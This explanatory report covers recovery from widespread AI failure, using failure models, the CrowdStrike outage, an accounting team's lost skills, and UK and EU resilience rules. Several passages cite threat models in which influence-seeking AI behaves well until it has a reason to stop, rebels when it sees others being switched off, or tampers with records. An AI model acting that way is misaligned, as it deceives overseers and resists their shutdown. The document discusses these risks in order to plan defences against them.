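Suppose restoring a firm's operations takes 1,000 crew-days, where a crew-day is the work one repair crew does in a day. The firm has 5 crews and can borrow 100 more from a regional pool. If only this firm fails, the 105 crews finish in about 10 days.

If 50 such firms fail together, the pool can lend each only 2 crews. Each firm then has 7 crews and needs about 143 days to repair the same damage, 15 times as long as before.

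Failing together delays recovery much less for firms with more crews of their own. If each firm had 50 crews, it would take about 7 days to recover when it failed alone and 19 days when all 50 firms failed at once.

In this version every firm recovers in the end. But suppose the region also loses 1 per cent of its remaining crews each day, as people fall ill and fuel runs short. A firm that fails alone still recovers in about 10 days. When all 50 fail together, each firm starts with only 7 crews, and with these losses they can do no more than 700 crew-days of work in total, however long the firm waits. Each firm needs 1,000 crew-days to recover, so none of them does.

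One answer to Ngo's question is that a failure becomes unrecoverable when the means of repair run out before the repairs are done. Growing dependence can bring a society closer to that point by making repairs take longer or by leaving fewer people who can do them. Hostile AI systems could speed up the loss of crews, but the example shows that ordinary shortages might be enough to prevent recovery.

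### Example B: ten services and their fallbacks

Ten essential services each have a manual fallback. Each fallback needs skilled staff, working equipment and trusted software, and each of these three conditions has a 90 per cent chance of being met.

If all 30 conditions are independent, each fallback has about a 73 per cent chance of working (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The chance that all ten work is about 4 per cent (0.9 to the thirtieth power), and the chance that all ten fail is about two in a million. If a single shared cause instead decides whether all 30 conditions hold, there is a 90 per cent chance that every fallback works and a 10 per cent chance that none does.

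| Outcome | Independent conditions | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| All ten fallbacks work | 4% | 90% |
| All ten fail | 0.0002% | 10% |
| Average number that work | 7.3 | 9 |
| Fewer than three work | 0.08% | 10% |

A shared cause of failure is worse than independent failures when the surviving services have to rebuild the others, although it looks better on average and usually no service fails. If failures are independent, about seven services normally survive, so the electricity company can power the phone network while engineers repair it, and the hospitals can treat injured crews. With a shared cause, the services either all work or all fail, so after a failure none can restore the others. If recovery needs at least three working services, it fails less than once in 1,000 times when failures are independent and one time in ten when they share a cause.

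A manager who looks at only one service would miss this danger, because the shared cause raises that service's own chance from 73 to 90 per cent. The manager has to ask what else would fail at the same time.

Even an unlikely shared cause can make total failure far more likely. Suppose the conditions are independent except for a 1 per cent chance of an event that ruins every fallback. The chance of total failure then rises from two in a million to about one in 100, roughly 5,000 times as high.

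Dung and Mai (2025) similarly argue that combining AI safety techniques gives much less protection if the techniques tend to fail under the same conditions.

### What happened when CrowdStrike's update failed

In July 2024 a common-cause failure hit organisations all over the world. The American company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a security program that watches for attacks on customers' computers. Shortly after 4 am UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. Meyers (2024), in *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, told Congress on the company's behalf that the update contained one more input than Falcon had rules for. CrowdStrike's checks had missed the mismatch, and the computers crashed.

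The CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The effects were disproportionate because many of CrowdStrike's customers run essential services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled surgery, and emergency phone lines had trouble. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025) records an insurer's estimate that the failure hit a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, and cost $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike had only 17.7 per cent of the market for this kind of software, so a supplier can make many systems fail at once without being close to a monopoly.

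CrowdStrike corrected the update within 78 minutes, but the correction did not by itself revive computers that had already crashed. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, say that somebody had to work on each affected machine directly. They measured the disruption by repeatedly checking whether hospitals' systems responded over the internet, which shows when a system came back but not what happened to patients. Of 2,232 American hospitals, 759 had detectable problems. About 58 per cent of the affected hospital services were back within six hours, and about 8 per cent were out for more than two days.

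One hospital group found the repair easier than that description suggests. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes the recovery at ECU Health, which runs nine hospitals in North Carolina. ECU Health counted 8,647 crashes among roughly 14,500 devices. Restarting fixed most of the computers once the corrected update was available, but 729 needed a technician, who typically started the machine in a restricted mode and deleted the faulty file. Most devices were working again within 24 hours.

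ECU Health was also fortunate. The update arrived just after midnight local time, when few people were using the patient record system, so enough of its servers were unaffected to keep the system running. The group had given clinical staff mobile phones a few months earlier. Many still worked, and nurses could use them to give patients their medicines when the nearest computer was down.

Airlines recovered from the same CrowdStrike outage at very different speeds. Delta cancelled 7,000 flights over five days and United nearly 1,500, according to Fortune (2024). The outage disrupted the system Delta uses to match crews with flights. OPB's *Delta’s CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million* (2024) reports that the airline had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, blamed the slow recovery on the airline's unusually heavy reliance on both CrowdStrike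 and Microsoft.

CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. By 29 July about 99 per cent of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online, Meyers said. Companies spent millions of hours on manual repairs, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*.

So organisations in many countries repaired most of the damage from a common-cause failure in ten days. That is encouraging, but the conditions were close to ideal. CrowdStrike found the cause quickly, the same repair worked on most machines, and more than 99 per cent of the world's Windows computers had never received the update. Many organisations also had their own technicians, like the firms in Example A that have 50 crews each.

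Nobody was trying to prevent the repairs either, although ECU Health had to warn its staff about scammers who might pose as technicians. If many automated systems failed together, there might be no single faulty file to delete. The supplier's automated repair tools might not help, because people would have to decide whether to trust the supplier.

### Switching off in stages

People who give up AI deliberately have an advantage over people whose systems fail, because they can choose the order in which systems are switched off. If the 50 firms in Example A abandoned their AI systems one at a time, each could use all 100 crews and be back to normal in about 10 days. It would take nearly 16 months for all 50 firms to finish.

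Switching AI systems off in stages over a year would be sensible if people had come to distrust them but they were doing no immediate harm. It would be a poor plan if they were already attacking. A misaligned system scheduled for the twelfth month would also have a year's notice, and in Christiano's account it might rebel when it saw others being switched off first. If the firms knew which systems were the most dangerous, they could switch those off immediately and stage the rest.

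Releasing updates in stages also helps to prevent common-cause failures. CrowdStrike now sends this kind of update to one group of customers at a time, so it can withdraw a faulty update before it reaches all of them.

### Rationing the repairs

Firms that have already failed together can still choose which of them to repair first. Example A has 350 crews, including the pool. If all of them could work on one firm at a time, the first firm would be running in 3 days, the twenty-fifth in 71 and the last in 143. No firm would wait longer than if the crews were split equally, and the average wait would fall by about half.

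Rationing matters even more when crews are disappearing. If 1 per cent of crews are lost each day, dividing them equally restores none of the 50 firms, but concentrating them restores 34, the first ten within five weeks. If those ten supply food, fuel and electricity, they may stop the loss of crews and save the other firms. But somebody needs the authority to set the order, and the firms at the end of the queue have to give up their own crews while they wait.

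Food limits how long people can wait for recovery, and Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* warns that even a dairy farm may be unable to feed its cows without its supply software. Utilities that depend on each other leave even less time to spare, since a power company may need working phones to restore the electricity that the phone company is waiting for.

### Working with what has not failed

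Ordinary software could help more than careful scheduling, because it reduces the amount of work. If clerks with spreadsheets and a working staff database could restore a basic service in 100 crew-days instead of 1,000, a firm with 7 crews would need about two weeks, even if all 50 firms had failed. It would still succeed if it lost 1 per cent of its crews a day. Christiano's statement that only some AI systems would fail supports the hope that this software would still work, as long as the failed systems haven't tampered with the spreadsheets and databases.

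Some AI might also remain usable. Christiano was most worried about the most sophisticated systems, so an older model stored offline might not be among those that failed. It would do the work less well than its successor but much better than people using pen and paper. Shulman imagined some countries losing control of their AI systems while others, such as Japan, kept control. The countries that kept control could then help the rest, much as working hospitals take patients from one whose systems are down.

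An older model has the advantage of being less likely to be able to carry out a complicated deception. But Christiano argues that influence-seeking systems behave well until they have a reason to stop, so the model's long record of good behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks. If the failure comes from a training method that developers have used for years, the older model may have the same flaw.

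### Building resilience in advance

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. Their main recommendation is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does.

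Many of the policies they list would help regardless of what AI turns out to be, including early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, more technical expertise in government and whistleblower protection. They also describe engineering methods directly relevant to recovery. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions, and a circuit breaker stops it automatically when it crosses a set limit. Simpler and more reliable AI systems could also supervise more capable ones.

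Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that would confine powerful AI to a few companies, partly because this creates single points of failure. When many products run on the same model, an attacker can exploit one weakness in all of them. Using many different models would make failures more independent than in Example B, where they share a cause. Small failures would probably become more common, but more services would survive each one and could help repair it.

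The essay proposes ways to make society resilient but gives little evidence that society already is. It also leaves out military AI, although Christiano named war as a likely trigger. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a single company could do catastrophic damage if its AI agent controlled almost every consumer device.

They also accept that spreading AI more widely by publishing models openly could backfire. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model no longer fails whenever a supplier does. But if the models turn out to be misaligned, nobody can recall the copies, and a superintelligent system would be harder to control.

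## How could a fallback vanish unnoticed, and what would keep it working?

A manual fallback can disappear while the AI system it backs up is working. Nobody uses the fallback on a normal day, so nothing goes wrong when the last trained clerk retires or somebody throws out the paper forms. Keeping the fallback ready costs money every year, though it is rarely needed. The written plan remains after the staff who could carry it out have left, and a manager who reads it may believe the hospital is prepared.

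### How an accounting team lost a skill

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a loss of this kind at AccComp, a pseudonym for a Finnish IT company with almost 1,000 employees. Its accountants kept the books of other companies, which included calculating depreciation, the amount by which a building, car or machine loses value each year. This is unusually complicated in Finland, because a company may enter one figure in its accounts and another in its tax return, and must then track the difference for years.

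A program the researchers call FixSyst did most of this work. An accountant typed in what an asset had cost and how the company planned to write it off. FixSyst worked out both figures and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's form. It was conventional software, not a modern AI model, and it was so reliable that the accountants stopped checking it. They rarely opened the built-in explanations of its calculations.

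In 2015 managers replaced FixSyst and the main accounting system with one general system. The accountants told them which features they wanted to keep, but couldn't list everything FixSyst did, because they no longer knew. One accountant recalled that the managers had left out some "luxury feature". It turned out to be the step that allocated the differences between the accounting and tax figures. Nobody did this step for two years, and the team noticed only when the balance sheets didn't match.

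As a precaution, AccComp had made one accountant responsible for attending outside training and teaching the others, according to Rinta-Kahila (2023), *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*. The company encouraged the rest to attend too, but didn't require it, and nobody tested their skills. The responsible accountant disliked the decision to drop FixSyst and left soon afterwards. A team leader later said, "All was well as long as we had FAMSyst in use." FAMSyst is the later study's name for FixSyst.

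The accountants recovered by studying the tax rules, copying FixSyst's old report into a spreadsheet and comparing their results with its past calculations. They wrote manuals for each other. AccComp sent them on compulsory courses and paid FixSyst's maker to sort out the hardest cases. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving.

This evidence comes from a single company, and only three of the people interviewed had worked with both systems. One of them had lost the skill, and another had never learned it. The case still helps because it explains why nobody warned of the loss. The managers relied on the accountants to say what the new system needed, and the accountants had forgotten too much to tell them. AccComp was lucky that it could still open the old program and hire the people who made it. An organisation that had abandoned AI because it no longer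 trusted the supplier might have neither option.

### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Jonathan Shelby (2026), a computer scientist at Oxford, writes about banks and other financial firms that cite human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". People can take over only if the firm employs enough of them, they can still work without the AI, and they practise often enough. Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" where a firm has closed down the manual process or let it deteriorate.

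One of Shelby's examples is a firm whose AI assistant answers customers' first questions, with a staffed contact centre that could take over all the calls. The firm may be tempted to shrink the centre. Suppose it needs 100 people to handle every call and cuts a tenth of the remaining staff each year because the assistant is doing well. After five years 59 are left, too few to handle every call, even though each cut looked sensible and nobody decided to abolish the fallback.

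Another example is a bank that replaces a rule-based program for monitoring payments with an AI model. If the bank scraps the old program, it has nothing to go back to. It may also not realise when the model is failing. A model whose accuracy is slipping still answers on time and in the right format, so a check that only tests whether the system is running won't detect the problem. Shelby therefore wants firms to decide in advance how many wrong answers count as a failure.

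Shelby says these losses are harder to spot because the committees that approve AI systems and the teams that plan for outages rarely share a register. A bank could thoroughly check an AI model for fairness and accuracy without anybody adding it to the list of systems the bank must be able to operate without. Shelby's examples are invented, though, and the paper does not measure how many real fallbacks would not work.

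*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) looks at what remains after an organisation removes an AI system. One kind of debris is "capability debris", the loss of human judgement and expertise that came from using the system. Organisations often assume that the lost skills will return by themselves, but they may find that they are short of skilled staff, nobody remembers the unwritten parts of the job, and people have lost confidence in their own decisions.

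Staff may also keep using categories and checklists designed around the AI, and its outputs may stay in the records as if they were facts. In the invented hospital, a clerk might still rely on the AI's estimate of how many nurses each ward needs long after the system is gone.

Frimpong's paper is mostly conceptual. It relies on Bainbridge and the AccComp study for its discussion of lost skills, so it doesn't independently confirm either. Frimpong also discusses a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned after the tool learned to mark down women's applications, but concedes that no public evidence shows how it affected recruiters' later judgement. Companies seldom publish what happens after they withdraw a system, and this is another reason lost skills stay hidden.

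### Five checks on a fallback

A reader can test a fallback by asking for five things. The hospital from the earlier example can bear three days without a new roster, so its answers might look like this:

| Check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Named staff | Three people on different shifts know that the job is theirs | The plan says "the rostering team", or relies on one expert |
| Recent practice | Each has built a roster without AI in the past three months | Each has taken a course, or has approved the AI's rosters |
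| Working controls | Staff have recently opened the drug cabinet with its key | The key is in a drawer and nobody has tried it since the lock changed |
| Clean copies | Staff have restored the offline staff list and stock records and checked them | The only backup is one the AI system can alter |
| Timed exercise | With the AI off, a usable whiteboard roster is ready within three days | Managers have talked the plan through in a meeting |

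The fallback must pass every check. AccComp would have failed the first, because its knowledge depended on one person, who could resign. The figures of three people and three months are judgement calls, and a harder skill would need more of both.

A control can work and still go unused. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident in February 2026 at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught and tightened around his throat. For more than 20 minutes, riders passed without thinking to press the marked stop button, which worked and needed no password or training. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

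The timed exercise is the hardest check to replace with paperwork. Discussing the plan would not have helped AccComp, because its accountants could not have named the missing step. An afternoon's exercise might not have helped either, because the mistake took months to appear in the balance sheets. At least once, the exercise has to cover a full cycle of work, such as a month of rosters or a year's accounts, and somebody has to compare the results with the AI system's.

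The hospital can do this without endangering patients by leaving the AI system running where the clerks can't see it, and using the AI's roster if theirs breaks a rule. But a system that is still running may be helping in ways nobody has noticed, for example by keeping the staff list up to date. So the hospital should sometimes really switch it off, perhaps for one ward at a time.

Exercises reveal a loss sooner. Suppose something breaks the fallback about once every five years, the AI system stops about once every ten, and the hospital repairs the fallback as soon as it discovers the problem. Without exercises, the hospital discovers the problem only when the AI stops, and the fallback will not work in about two of every three stoppages. With a yearly exercise, that falls to about one stoppage in 11, and with an exercise every three months, to about one in 40. The odds are worse for skills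 like AccComp's, which take years to rebuild after somebody notices the loss.

### What the rules require

British financial regulation comes closest to these five checks. The Financial Conduct Authority's rules, *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, require a firm to identify its important business services, set an "impact tolerance" for each (much the same as a tolerable outage), and be able to stay within it during a "severe but plausible" disruption. The firm must also document the people, technology and information each service needs, test regularly, and fix the weaknesses it finds. Under the guidance, firms should consider the loss of technology, key people and outside suppliers, as well as the corruption of data.

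The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, requires every tolerance to include a length of time. A tolerance can also include a level of service, such as a minimum percentage of normal capacity. A service that keeps running on unreliable data does not count as within its tolerance. If a bank noticed that its AI model was giving prompt but wrong answers, it therefore could not count that service as within tolerance. Firms had until the end of March 2025 to show that they could meet their tolerances.

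These rules do not require people to be able to do the work without AI. A bank could plan to replace a failed model with another company's, which would not help if people had stopped trusting both. The PRA allows tests on paper as well as simulations and tests of live systems, and it does not expect firms to cope with implausible disruptions. After the US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026, a bank could hardly call the loss of one AI supplier implausible. Whether it is plausible to lose every supplier at once is more debatable, so a bank might never test for it.

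The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists a continuity policy and backup and recovery procedures among DORA's requirements. The text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman requires firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year and have spares for all critical components. The tests must assess whether critical functions could continue in severe but plausible scenarios, according to Advisera's *Article 25*.

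More detailed rules under DORA require a firm's continuity policy to ensure "that sufficient resources are available", in Springlex's copy (2024). That partly answers Shelby's complaint about plans without resources. But the recovery plans described in Springlex's *Article 26 ICT response and recovery plans* (2024) concentrate on keeping computer systems available and restoring them, so a firm that has decided never to restore its AI system needs a different plan.

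The EU AI Act, which covers far more than finance, requires that people be able to bring a high-risk AI system to a halt "in a safe state". An organisation that has reason to think such a system presents a risk must suspend its use. Developers "may" use backups and similar measures to make a system robust, but they don't have to. So once these duties apply, the law could require a hospital to switch off a system without ever having required it to keep a way of managing without one. Shelby reports that EU negotiators provisionally agreed in May 2026 to defer the main high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

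Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, examined forty legal and policy documents on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. Perez also examined American continuity rules for health data, the electricity grid and banks, and concluded that none requires the capacity to deliver a service without AI.

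Perez does not cite DORA or the British rules for this conclusion, but it fits their wording too. In practice the British rules may demand more than their wording suggests. If a bank has no substitute for an AI model and cannot stay within its tolerance when the model fails, it must keep some other way to do the work to comply. These rules apply only to financial firms, so they put no such pressure on a hospital or a water company. Even the AI Kill Switch Act, still before Congress, would only have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring a switch to "a backup system or an earlier version", and an earlier version may be another AI model.

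### What the law could require instead

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to keep essential services going when an AI system stops. Each sector's rules would define a minimum short of normal service, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, authorising payments or keeping the water running. The authority that can order a shutdown would also need its own plan for working without the systems it had ordered people to stop.

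This is a sensible way to limit the cost, because a minimum service needs far fewer trained people than a full one. But an organisation could comply by writing another fictional plan. Inspectors would learn much more if they could ask for a timed exercise as well as the plan.

Perez's other proposals would limit the damage before and during a shutdown:

- **Manual stop controls:** equipment that an AI agent operates would have a clearly marked control that anyone present could use, without a password or technical knowledge.
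- **Delayed finality:** certain actions would not become irreversible at once. A bank might hold a transfer before settling it, or keep a deleted file recoverable. The rule would make exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous.
- **Offline records:** organisations would keep copies of essential records that the agent cannot reach, and test whether they can restore them. Individuals would have a right to keep their own medical and financial records in a similar "vault".

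In the hospital, a two-hour delay on routine drug orders would have given the pharmacist time to cancel the excess painkillers, and an offline copy of the stock records might have revealed the false totals. These measures are cheaper than keeping a trained workforce, but they do not replace one, because somebody still has to write Thursday's roster.

The case for preparing is stronger if people often fail to stop harmful systems. Perez had two language models classify reports of harm from AI, and about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents analysed involved no stop. Where a stop had been possible and the harm was physical or came from an AI agent, people usually lacked the technical means to carry it out.

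### Does practice work?

Power companies and airlines have thought about this problem for longer than most organisations that use AI. The body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid has since 2011 run GridEx, an exercise held every two years in which utilities respond to a simulated attack. The real grid keeps running normally, so GridEx mainly tests communication and decisions, and is a weaker test of whether a crew can still work a particular substation by hand.

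After the 2015 attack in Ukraine, American senators pressed for simpler controls in the most important parts of the grid. A law passed in 2019 set up a two-year pilot programme to study ways of isolating and defending critical equipment, including non-digital and manual controls, but did not require utilities to install them. The best evidence for such controls is still Ukraine's recovery from the attack.

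In 2013, the US aviation regulator issued a safety alert advising airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. But hand flying seems to be the skill that lasts best. The pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had much more trouble navigating without the computer, so practice at working out the aircraft's position might do more good. A hospital could make the same mistake by having clerks practise filling in the whiteboard when the hard part is deciding who can work on Thursday.

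AccComp is weaker evidence for practice in advance, because its accountants relearned their job only after they had no choice. It does suggest that training works better when it is compulsory. One accountant recalled tuning out during internal training while FixSyst was running, because the program already took care of everything, but the same people learned once they had to do the calculations themselves.

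### The price of keeping people ready

AccComp's accounting manager said that profit margins in his industry were so thin that automation was "the way to go", and that managing fixed assets by hand threatened to use up almost all the profit. A company that kept its accountants practised at doing this work by hand might lose customers to a cheaper rival that did not. This is a good argument for applying the duty to every company in a sector, so that companies that maintain these skills are not put at a disadvantage.

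Manual practice can also take little staff time. If the hospital has three named clerks who each build a roster by hand one day a month and join two exercises a year, each lasting two days, the total is 48 working days a year, or a little over a fifth of one full-time job. Practising one day in five, the level tested in Park, Kim and Han's model, would take about three-fifths of a job. The hospital also doesn't have to do this for every use of AI. Shelby recommends only light treatment for tools that matter little and are easy to replace, which might include a program that types up notes.

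Manual capacity is also somewhat useful on normal days. The same manager who complained about margins valued what his staff had relearned, because people who understand a calculation can see when the software has got it wrong. Clerks who still build rosters by hand will probably be better at judging the AI's proposals, and might notice sooner when the system is misbehaving.

Safety is a more serious objection. Errors and unclear entries were common in AccComp's reports until it adopted FixSyst, which eliminated them. Going back to manual work means accepting more mistakes, and in a hospital some could kill. During practice, staff can reduce the risk by having the AI system check their work afterwards. In a real shutdown they would lose that protection, and staff who hadn't practised would make more mistakes than those who had.

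Suspending a service is sometimes safer than running it manually. The FCA advises a firm to resume a degraded service only if this does more good than leaving it off until the problem is fixed, and the PRA notes that suspending a service may do less harm when a firm can't vouch for its data. If the hospital's prescription records might be false, its best plan may be to postpone routine operations and send urgent patients elsewhere. That plan also needs practice and a current agreement with a hospital that doesn't depend on the same AI system.
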